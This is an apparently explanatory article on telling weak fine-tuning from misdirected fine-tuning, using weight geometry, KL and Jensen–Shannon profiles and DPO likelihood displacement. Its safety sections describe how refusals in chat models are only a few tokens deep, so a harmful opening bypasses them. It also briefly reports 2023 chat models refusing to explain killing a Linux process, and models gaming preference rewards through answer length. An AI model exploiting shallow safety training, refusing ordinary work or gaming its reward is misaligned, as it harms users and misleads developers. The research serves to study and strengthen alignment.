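# Telling too little change from wrong change in fine-tuned models

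## What counts as too little change, and what as wrong change?

A large language model gets its behaviour from two phases of training. During pretraining, a developer trains a neural network on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. During post-training, also commonly called fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on far less material so that it answers questions, follows instructions, refuses certain requests or solves problems more reliably.

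Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to give short answers, and afterwards its answers are as long as before. Training may have barely changed the model, or it may have changed the model a good deal, but in the wrong way. For instance, the training answers may also have been unusually cheerful, and the model may have learned the cheerfulness instead of the brevity. More training may help in the first case, but will probably make matters worse in the second. Measuring answer length alone does not show which of these happened.

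### The training methods

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens of real text more probable. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model that completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with unrelated fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

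Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pretraining but on different text. The developer collects prompts x with good responses y and trains the model to lower the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the response. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as imitation of an expert. The result depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and errors can compound in situations unlike them.

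Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on responses it generates itself. People compare pairs of responses, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more probable. Most developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a response can score well and still serve the user badly.

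Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, it lowers the loss

−log σ( β [ log π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x) ] ),

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the balance between fitting the preferences and staying near the starting model. The loss falls when the chosen response gains on the rejected one, relative to where both began.

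Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward used in RLHF with a rule that checks whether the response is right, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution (*Sparsity Curse*, 2026). RLVR suits mathematics and programming, where such rules exist.

Developers often run several of these stages in sequence, so "base model" here means the model immediately before the stage under study. That model may be purely pretrained or may have already been through SFT.

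### Size and direction

Two objects describe what a training stage did. One is the weight update, Δθ, which is the list of all weights after training minus the same list before. (For a single weight matrix W, the symbol is ΔW.) The other is the shift in the model's next-token probabilities on some chosen text. The usual summary of that shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

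KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · ln( P(token) / Q(token) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ, and a KL value is hard to interpret without knowing which model comes first.

To connect change with success, let Ω be a number that measures how well the model does what the developer wants. It could be the average score of its answers, or the probability of a correct response. For a small update, calculus gives

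gain in Ω ≈ ∇Ω · Δθ = |∇Ω| |Δθ| cos φ.

Here ∇Ω is the gradient, the direction in weight space in which Ω rises fastest, |Δθ| is the length of the update, and φ is the angle between the two. The relation holds to first order. The base model and the goal fix |∇Ω| before training starts, which leaves two ways for the update to fail. If |Δθ| is tiny, the gain is tiny even when φ is zero. If φ is near 90 degrees, even a large update barely raises Ω, and beyond 90 degrees it lowers Ω.

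Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) base a method on this relation in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. They take a model trained with DPO or RLHF and move its weights further along the same Δθ, without more training. This helps only if Δθ points towards better alignment with human preference, a property they call the "quality" of Δθ. Otherwise, it amplifies whatever spurious patterns the model has learned.

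The geometry of high-dimensional spaces also makes an update's length a poor guide to how much it improves the model. In a space with a billion dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed gradient is typically about 0.00003. Almost every possible update is therefore nearly irrelevant to any given goal, so an update that helps with the goal at all must get its direction from the training signal.

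### A worked example with three tokens

This example uses a single position in a text and a vocabulary of three tokens: a neutral one, a good one that the developer wants, and a bad one. The goal is Ω = P(good) − P(bad). The KL figures below are KL(fine-tuned ‖ base).

| Model | Neutral | Good | Bad | KL from base (nats) | Gain in Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
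| Fine-tune A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.111 | +0.20 |
| Fine-tune B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.111 | −0.20 |
| Fine-tune C | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.0012 | +0.02 |

For A, the sum is 0.30 ln(0.30/0.50) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.25 ln 1, or −0.153 + 0.265 + 0, which is about 0.11. B has the same total because its terms are the same, with the good and bad tokens exchanged. (With the base model first, both totals are 0.108.) KL cannot distinguish A, which succeeded, from B, which went wrong, because the formula doesn't account for which token the developer wanted. It does identify C as the model that hardly changed.

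To first order, the change in the goal is the length of its gradient times the length of the shift times the cosine of the angle between them. If we treat the three probabilities as the weights, A's shift is (−0.20, +0.20, 0), with length 0.283; B's is (−0.20, 0, +0.20), also with length 0.283; and C's is (−0.02, +0.02, 0), with length 0.028. The goal's gradient is (0, +1, −1), with length 1.414. A and C lie at 60 degrees to it, and B lies at 120 degrees. A therefore gains 1.414 × 0.283 × 0.5 = 0.20. B's shift is as long as A's, but its cosine is −0.5, so B loses 0.20. C has the same angle as A but a tenth of the length, so it gains 0.02. The relation is exact here because this goal is a linear function of the probabilities.

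C's shift is a tenth of A's, but its KL is about a ninety-fourth of A's, because KL grows roughly with the square of the shift when shifts are small. A KL a hundred times smaller can therefore accompany an effect only ten times smaller. If the developer always takes the most probable token, C and the base model both produce the neutral token every time. Anyone who read only those outputs would conclude that training had done nothing, even though it had moved the model in the right direction.

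### Where the first-order relation breaks down

The relation is linear, so it ignores how the goal curves around the base model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) applies the same expansion to the loss on single training examples and gives the neglected remainder as a term of order |Δθ|², so the error grows faster than the update. Suppose the model moves a multiple t of some fixed update. With curvature included, the gain is roughly gt − ½ht², where g is the first-order gain from the fixed update and h is the strength of the downward bend. The gain peaks at t = g/h, returns to zero at t = 2g/h and is negative beyond that. An update that starts in the right direction can therefore leave the model worse than the base model if it goes too far.

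How small an update has to be for a linear approximation to hold is an empirical question. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured the first-order error for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on two simple tasks, sentiment classification and tracking a coin through a series of flips. The errors ranged from about 0.0007 to 0.018 and were smaller for the two largest models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation when a penalty keeps the weights near their starting point during fine-tuning. It also cites earlier experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning did not always behave linearly.

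Even the second-order version of the formula becomes less accurate with heavier training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used such a formula to predict how much fine-tuning on code would damage a model's performance on its pretraining text. The prediction was accurate for low learning rates and small amounts of data. As either grew, it became less accurate and usually overstated the damage. A long reinforcement learning run is unlikely to stay in the range where the simple formula is accurate, so for such runs the relation is more useful for sorting failures than for forecasting gains.

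Curvature also explains how a random update can ruin a model even though its first-order effect should be tiny. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) added a random update to a small model, matching the size of a real post-training update, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%.

### Failures that the simple split hides

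**Overshoot** is a change in the right direction that goes too far. Lambert recalls chat models of 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently because of the word "kill". Developers wanted caution about violent requests, but the models applied it to system administration too. Lambert adds that deployment settings such as the system prompt also contributed. A related pattern is over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps climbing during training while real quality rises, levels off and then declines. A change has overshot if some earlier or smaller version of it would have been better than the final one.

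**Change that does not carry over** improves the model on what it trained on and nowhere else. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models followed directions through city streets. The models were trained with absolute directions, such as north and east, and tested with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the test from 80.8% to 91.8%. SFT lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%, although performance under the training rules improved. The SFT result is overfitting, in which the model fails on new cases even though the measure is sound. Lambert distinguishes this from over-optimisation, in which the measure itself was never quite right.

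The gap can open without any change of task. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BRAT*, took 128 mathematics prompts, computed an update from 16 sampled responses to each, and asked how well it served 48 other responses to the same prompts. Their yardstick is a cosine between two patterns: how much each response deserves to gain or lose probability given its reward, and how much it actually gains or loses. Across three base models the cosine fell about ninefold from the training responses to the fresh ones. What remained was real, well above what shuffled rewards produce by chance, but most of the apparent alignment was specific to the sample. They write the true gain as

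M × (alignment on the sample − gap),

where M is the overall size of the shift in log-probability and the gap is the part of the alignment that does not generalise. Repeated passes over the same responses increase M, and with it the cost of the gap.

**Mixed change.** Most fine-tunes teach a model several things at once. In the preference data that Zheng and colleagues used, the preferred responses averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. Some of their models seem to have learned length as a shortcut. When the researchers slightly amplified the change from fine-tuning, the answers grew much longer and the reward did not keep improving. A good effect and a bad one can cancel out in the average, so a mixed change is easy to mistake for too little change.

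Wrong change can occur without bad data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studies models that give unsafe, discriminatory or privacy-violating responses after fine-tuning on data that is acceptable in its original context. A model's structure can also link changes that should be separate. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) compared the gradient that makes a model more confident of a fact with the gradient for the fact's negation. Logical consistency would require the two to point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but in the models they tested the cosine was about +0.85. A small update towards a true statement will therefore often raise the score of its negation too, and choosing the step size carefully does not prevent this.

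**Faulty evaluation.** Sometimes test scores don't reflect whether the training worked. The most common reason is noise. Lambert reports that in the Olmo 3 project, scores from repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. With one run per model, the difference between two equally good models on GPQA would have a standard deviation of about two points, so a two-point gain is weak evidence of a real difference. Bias is harder to spot. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, has a plain version and one that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. One of the models that Zheng and colleagues modified gained 10.1 points on the plain version but 2.4 on the corrected one.

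### Size in weights, activations and outputs

There are at least three ways to measure how much a model changed. A researcher can compare its weights, its activations (the intermediate values that the network computes while reading a text) or its output probabilities before and after fine-tuning. These measures can disagree, so the researcher's conclusion can depend on which one they choose.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the most direct comparison in *RL's Razor*. They tested how well various measures predict forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task, in a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. KL between base and fine-tuned outputs on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 52% to 55% for changes in activations and 34% to 58% for changes in weights. Large weight changes sometimes came with no forgetting,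 and small ones sometimes with a lot. In their language models, KL explained only 71% of the variation, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its own models, methods and datasets. Output KL looks like the best single measure of size for predicting forgetting, though a larger KL does not reliably mean more of it.

Number formats can badly distort the weight measure. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, which has so few digits that a small adjustment is rounded away. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning seemed to leave many weights untouched in this format. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, no weights stayed untouched, and performance was identical. Counting altered weights would have made two equally good models look very different.

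Small output differences do not guarantee similar internals either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that the KL between two models can approach zero even when no linear transformation maps one model's internal representations onto the other's. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that a small distance between the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, does guarantee similarity. Logits can differ widely on tokens that are improbable under both models while barely raising the KL, because KL gives those tokens little weight.

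### Wrong by what standard?

You can measure the size of a change without knowing its goal, but you need the goal to call the change wrong. In the three-token example, a developer who wanted only fewer neutral answers would count A and B as equal successes. In Altaf's measurements, the real post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, turns it into a working assistant. The update also raises the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on Wikipedia from 18.1 to 50.1, because an assistant no longer writes like a web page. As a predictor of plain text, the model got much worse. Likewise, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train models that learned new mathematics but lost older skills. Whether this is a success depends on whether the goal included keeping those skills.

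A usable goal has to specify the intended behaviour, the prompts on which it should appear and the abilities the model must keep. The developer should set this goal before looking at the results. Otherwise almost any outcome can be called a partial success.

### Why the remedies differ

If a model has moved too little in a good direction, the developer wants a larger |Δθ|, which more training steps, a higher learning rate or a weaker penalty on drift may provide. Sometimes, though, the training signal is missing. In RLVR, if the model solves a problem on every attempt or on none, all attempts earn the same reward, so there is no basis for favoring one over another and further passes over that problem don't help. Lambert notes that many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

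None of this helps when cos φ is negative. Doubling the length of such an update roughly doubles the harm, so the developer has to change its direction by using different examples, different preference labels or a different reward. Mixed change needs the same kind of repair, to break the link between the wanted feature and the unwanted one, such as quality and length. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* warns that removing individually harmful examples may not be enough.

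Overshoot calls for less of the same training, through either an earlier checkpoint or a stronger penalty on drift. If the change does not generalize, the natural remedy is more varied prompts and fresh responses. Zhou and colleagues also reduce each token's influence as its probability moves away from its value when the model generated the response.

The evaluation and the training code are worth checking first, since both take little effort to check and a fault in either can look like the other failures. Lambert's rule of thumb for the code is that post-training rarely shifts scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU by much, so a sudden fall of 10 to 20 points usually means that something in the set-up is broken.

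## How far did the outputs move, and at which tokens?

After confirming that the evaluation and training code work, a researcher can measure how far training moved the model's next-token probabilities. The researcher runs the base model and the fine-tuned model over the same fixed text, usually a prompt with a response, and records the probabilities that each assigns to the next token at every position. Computing a divergence between the two distributions gives one number per position. Averaging these numbers over many texts shows how far the probabilities moved at the first token of a response, at the second, and so on.

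Both models have to process the same text. If each wrote its own response, the wording would soon differ, and a comparison at the fiftieth token would be between unrelated sentences. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the base model, here an already post-trained chat model, write one reply to each test conversation. It then scores every model on that reply using the exact KL divergence over the full vocabulary.

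### Choices that change the result

Swapping the two models in the KL formula can change the result a lot. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. In the first row below, training raises one token's probability from near zero in the base model. In the second, training lowers one token's probability from about one half to near zero.

| Change at one position | KL(fine-tuned‖base) | KL(base‖fine-tuned) | Jensen–Shannon |
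|---|---|---|---|
| Token rises from 0.001 to 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Token falls from 0.5 to 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 | 0.21 |

A developer who wants a model to stop doing something should also compute KL with the base model first, because KL in that order increases more when fine-tuning makes a likely token unlikely. Researchers call the two orders forward and reverse KL, but which is which depends on the model they treat as the target, so it is safer to write out the order.

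Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the choice. It compares each model with M, the average of their two distributions:

JS = ½ KL(base‖M) + ½ KL(fine-tuned‖M).

The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, prefer JS to KL partly because JS is symmetric. JS also never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average. But this ceiling also means JS barely distinguishes large changes from very large ones. If the rare token in the first row had started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, KL(fine-tuned‖base) would be 6.2 instead of 2.8, while JS would rise only from 0.21 to 0.22.

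JS also stays defined when one model gives a token zero probability and the other does not, which happens often because many researchers truncate the distributions. The Qwen Pilot Team use top-p truncation, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p and drops the rest. Developers often apply the same rule when generating text, so the comparison covers only tokens that the model could produce. But truncation can erase small shifts. With p = 0.95, if training raises the top token's probability from 0.96 to 0.99, both truncated distributions contain only that token and the divergence is zero. The team repeated their main measurement with other values of p and with estimates of the full distributions, and found the same pattern.

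A narrower comparison can leave out a change that the developer wanted. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train models to answer factual questions and compared only the first token of each answer. They took the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model ranked highest and rescaled both models' probabilities over those ten to sum to one. They did this because a pretrained model often opens with a filler word such as "the", while the fine-tuned model goes straight to the answer.

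Suppose the pretrained model gives "the" 0.90, "Paris" 0.08 and "Lyon" 0.02, and the fine-tuned model gives "Paris" 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2. Over all three tokens, KL(fine-tuned‖base) is 2.3 nats. If the probabilities of the two city names are rescaled to sum to one, it is zero, because both models give "Paris" four times the probability of "Lyon". The rescaled figure is right for checking whether the relative probabilities of the cities changed. But it would mislead someone who had trained the model to answer directly, because it leaves out the drop in the probability of "the".

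With this rescaled measure, Ye and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B was closer to its pretrained state after training on 240 examples than on 60, but farther away again with more examples. It moved furthest when the pretrained model had not known the facts in the training data. Its accuracy on facts it had known well fell as the divergence rose. The amount and kind of data affected both divergence and accuracy, so the correlation does not prove that the divergence caused the drop in accuracy. It is consistent, though, with the link Shenfeld and colleagues found between output KL and forgetting.

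### Whose text, and how to add it up

The Qwen Pilot Team score text from the fine-tuned model, which shows how far the base model would have to move to produce the same solutions. Scoring text from the base model, as *ShallowDefend* does, shows where the fine-tuned model would now diverge from it. Sometimes neither is enough. A model that always refuses harmful requests will never write a harmful answer, so only text from another source can show its probabilities in the middle of one.

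KL has a useful property when the text comes from the fine-tuned model itself. The KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses is then the sum of the per-position values, averaged over responses y:

KL(fine-tuned‖base) = E_y [ Σ_t KL_t(fine-tuned‖base) ].

On any other text, the same sum may be informative, but it is not the KL between the models' responses. JS values at individual positions do not add up to the JS between whole responses. The JS between two distributions over whole responses cannot exceed 0.69, but a sum of JS values over a thousand positions easily can.

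Totals also need to be judged against the length of the response. Ma and colleagues reproduced MTSA, an earlier safety-training method, on the chat model Qwen3-8B. MTSA trains the model until safe replies have gained a set margin over unsafe ones, which Ma and colleagues at first rescaled to about one nat. Training reached that target, but the model's behaviour did not change. Over a 200-token reply, one nat is only 0.005 nats per token. On the original scale, the target was about 350 nats, and safe replies averaged 84.8% across five multi-turn tests, compared with 46.1% before training.

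A mean over positions can be the same for a few large changes as for many small ones. If 20 positions in a 1,000-token response have a KL of 1 nat and the rest have zero, the mean is 0.02 nats and the total is 20. A response with 0.02 nats at every position has the same mean and total, but its median is 0.02 rather than zero. Percentiles or a histogram should therefore accompany any average.

### Few positions move after reinforcement learning

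The most detailed profiles of this kind come from the Qwen Pilot Team, who examined two versions of the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B, each trained with a different RLVR recipe. SimpleRL constrains the training tightly, while DAPO has no penalty on drift from the base model and lets a token's probability rise further in each update. The team sampled 32 responses to each problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and computed JS at every position.

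More than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero after DAPO, and more than 98% after SimpleRL. At that rate, a 1,000-token solution would have fewer than 170 positions that moved noticeably under DAPO and fewer than 20 under SimpleRL. Both models still became much better at mathematics, and swapping tokens between the base and trained models showed that a small number of token choices accounted for the gain.

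Part of this sparsity arises because much of a mathematical solution is predictable. Any competent model will continue "2 + 3 =" with the same digit. The positions that did not move were mostly ones where the models were confident, often numerals, operators and other structural parts of equations. But predictable text cannot explain all of the sparsity, because the team found a much broader shift when they trained the same base model with SFT, with higher divergence across the entire response. The comparison is imperfect, since each trained model was scored on its own writing and the base model may have found the SFT responses less predictable.

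Under both RLVR recipes, average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little towards the end. The team link the early peak to choosing an approach to the problem, and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping. The SFT model also moved most near the start. These are averages over many responses, but in single responses large values appeared sporadically throughout.

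A list of affected words is a poor substitute for looking at positions. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the two models barely differed at the great majority of its occurrences, and whether they diverged depended on where it stood in the argument. SimpleRL mostly changed predictions where the base model had been uncertain, while DAPO also changed some that the base model had been confident in.

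Ranking runs by how many positions moved can give the opposite order from ranking them by how far the most affected positions moved. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the team trained with DAPO under two limits on how far an update could raise a token's probability. The stricter limit left more positions with near-zero change, but the most affected positions moved further than under the looser one.

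### Changes confined to the opening of a response

Safety training can produce an even more concentrated profile. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pretrained models behind them. They took 330 harmful instructions, had another model write a harmful answer to each, and measured KL along those answers. In both families it was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. They called this pattern shallow safety alignment. (Lin and colleagues had noticed related shifts, largely in stylistic tokens.)

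The chat models' refusals are highly uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test the effect of such an opening alone, Qi and colleagues supplied one to the pretrained models, which had received no safety training, and let them continue. Depending on its wording, the opening reduced the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for pretrained Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for pretrained Gemma-7B. The pretrained models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect by making them start one.

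But this protection depends on the first few tokens. If a response doesn't start with a refusal, the chat model's later token probabilities are close to those of a model without safety training.

Qi and colleagues trace this to gaps in the training signal. In SFT, the model imitates human-written examples, and people do not naturally write responses that start helping with a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward applies to responses the model generates. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

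Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add an explanation based on gradients in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. For a training loss of −ln p on the correct next token, the derivative with respect to that token's logit is −(1 − p). Its magnitude is therefore 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, but only 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. A pretrained model assigns a low probability to the first word of a refusal. After "I cannot fulfill your", it assigns a high probability to the next word, so it learns little from that word.

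Their proof assumes that, beyond some position, the base model gives every next token in the training responses a probability above 1 − ε. The squared size of the matrix of derivatives that links logits to probabilities is then below 2ε, so the size of the gradient of the late-position probabilities with respect to the weights is below C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the weights affect the logits. With a small enough learning rate, the probabilities at these positions stay close to the base model's from one training step to the next. The result covers both SFT and DPO.

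Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. In pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, where many words could come next, but far from the near-certainty the theorem assumes. At ε = 0.5, the bound of 2ε equals 1, which every probability distribution satisfies. The measurements therefore support a weaker claim than the theorem, that the model learns less from later tokens than from the opening ones, but still learns something from them.

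Outputs that barely moved at late positions therefore don't prove that the developer trained for too short a time. Repeating the same examples gives the model little new to learn at those positions. Different examples can help. When Qi and colleagues trained on responses that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, the divergence extended further into the response.

### Deeper and relocated changes

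Two methods from late 2026 aim to change where safety training acts. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) trains reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for assessing a request's safety within that reasoning, while also training it on mathematics and programming. KL(fine-tuned‖base) stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general prompts.

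A developer would hope for this profile, and the models' behaviour is consistent with it. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the safe-reasoning score on one benchmark rose from 24.6 to 77.9, while the average on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. The late part of the profile is harder to interpret because the average at position k includes only responses with at least k tokens, so it rests on fewer and longer responses as k grows. Some of the sustained divergence may also come from the wording of the set pattern of safety reasoning that the method teaches.

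In Ma and colleagues' work, the change is still concentrated, but at different tokens. Their system prompt tells the model to write a line about the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its responses to the last turn of a conversation, in one version only for making the right decision. The researchers measured the base model without the prompt, the base model with it, and the trained model with it.

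The third model differed from the second throughout the assessment of intent, most around the decision and progressively less after it. Both differed sharply from the base model from the first token onward. Without the second model, it would have been easy to mistake a large shift caused by the prompt alone for an effect of training. The same error is possible in any comparison where the fine-tuned model gets a chat format or system prompt and the base model does not.

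The set-up weakens the claim about the decision, because the scored text is the base model's ordinary reply, which contains no decision line. The researchers took the decision's position from the models' own responses. By that position, both prompted models are well into a reply in the wrong format, so they may converge partly because each is continuing that reply. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers wrote the decision into the response themselves, and forcing a refusal made even the untrained model safe in every case.

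### Large divergence at tokens that matter little

A high divergence at a token position does not mean that the position is closely related to the training goal. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a form of safety training where a model learns from a copy of itself. The copy has the same weights, but its prompt includes guidelines about refusing harmful requests, and training pulls the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The divergence here is between the model and its prompted copy, so it shows what training would change rather than what it has already changed.

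About 8% of tokens carried more than 80% of the total KL. The researchers sorted these tokens by the most probable token under each version of the model. They classed a position as safety-critical if it marked a turn towards refusal, a closer look at the user's intent or an explicit mention of risk. These positions made up 29.0% of the group and 48.3% of its KL. The rest, which carried just over half of the group's KL, were function words, task-specific substitutions, and positions where both versions had the same most probable token but gave it different probabilities.

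During training, the safety-critical classes accounted for an even smaller share of the KL across whole responses, averaging 7.3%. The earlier figures imply about 39% of the total (48.3% of roughly 80%), so the share depends on when it is measured and on which text.

Tokens labelled irrelevant can evidently still carry some of the intended behaviour, even when the change to them looks purely stylistic. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on one class of tokens at a time. Training only on tokens about intent raised its average safety score from 54.4 to 89.3, while training only on punctuation and function words such as "the" raised it to 75.6.

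### What the shape of a profile suggests

A flat profile near zero suggests that training did little, at least on the text tested. Ma and colleagues describe a failure that would produce such a profile. When they applied DPO with its published settings to Qwen3-8B, the model scored no differently from the untrained one, and they found that the weight update was far too small. A higher learning rate and eight passes over the data brought the average share of safe replies to 80.2%. Before training harder, though, a developer should try other prompts. Anyone who tested the models from *SAVeR²* only on general questions would find a nearly flat profile and miss the large change on harmful ones.

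A change concentrated at a few tokens suggests that training altered a few decisions and left the rest of the model's writing alone. Whether that is enough depends on the goal. In mathematics, better choices at a few tokens can be enough to reach a correct solution. But a developer who wants a model to remain safe at any point in a response needs training to change more than the first sentence.

A diffuse profile is consistent with a broad change in style, format or knowledge, such as one caused by SFT on text unlike the model's own. A difference in set-up can also produce one, so the set-up should be checked. In *ShallowDefend*, the untrained model differed from the base model at every position only because it was given a different prompt.

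None of these shapes shows whether the model moved in the right direction. As with fine-tunes A and B in the three-token example, a model that had learned to refuse and one that had learned to comply more eagerly could both have a sharp peak at the first token. Recovering the direction takes a signed measure on text whose quality the developer already knows. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses one on unsafe responses:

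δ(t) = log π_unaligned(y_t) − log π_aligned(y_t).

A positive value means that the aligned model gives the unsafe token y_t a lower probability than the unaligned model does. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with a baseline method of safety training and 9.0 with a staged one. With natural logarithms, this makes the typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely under the baseline method and about 8,100 times less likely under the staged one.

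## Did probability move towards the intended answers?

A signed measure can cover a whole response as well as a single token. For a response y to a prompt x, such as a correct solution, a refusal or a harmful reply, the change in log-probability is

Δ(y) = log π_tuned(y|x) − log π_base(y|x).

Δ is positive if training made the response more probable and negative if it made the response less probable. In the three-token example, fine-tunes A and B have the same KL, but Δ distinguishes them. Under A, Δ is +0.59 for the good token and zero for the bad token, and under B these values are swapped.

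### A growing margin can hide a loss

DPO trains on the margin, which is Δ for the chosen response minus Δ for the rejected one. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −10. Training could then produce a margin of 8 in several ways:

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Chosen response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −7 | −15 | 8 | 20 times higher |
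| Only rejected falls | −10 | −18 | 8 | unchanged |
| Both fall | −12 | −20 | 8 | 86% lower |

With β = 0.1, the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37 in every row. A developer who watches only the loss or the margin will not notice that the chosen response became less likely in the last row. They need to track the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately.

A fall in the intended response's probability is not always a failure. If a response has a log-probability of −10, the model would write it word for word about once in 22,000 attempts, so making it rarer has little direct effect. Whether the fall is a failure depends on which other responses became more likely.

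### Which responses gain instead

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of chosen responses while the training loss improves. The paper calls this benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement and the model answered with one token to say whether it agreed. The researchers first used SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". When it learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell only from 0.98 to 0.39, yet "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained.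 The smaller fall was the worse failure. (These figures are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs.)

The cause is how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden state, and has another vector for each token. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its vector and the hidden state. Training on a preference pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and what remains may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

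For example, suppose each token's vector is a single number for how negative the token is: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. A step of size s changes the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2s, −s and +s. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Real training also moves the token vectors, which this example holds fixed. Still, OLMo-1B behaved much like this. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

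For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨Σ h(chosen), Σ h(rejected)⟩ − ‖Σ h(chosen)‖².

Each sum adds the model's hidden states h over the positions of one response. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, the researchers trained models on subsets of 512 preference pairs with different scores. Subsets with higher scores always produced larger falls, and the chosen responses gained probability in the subsets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls.

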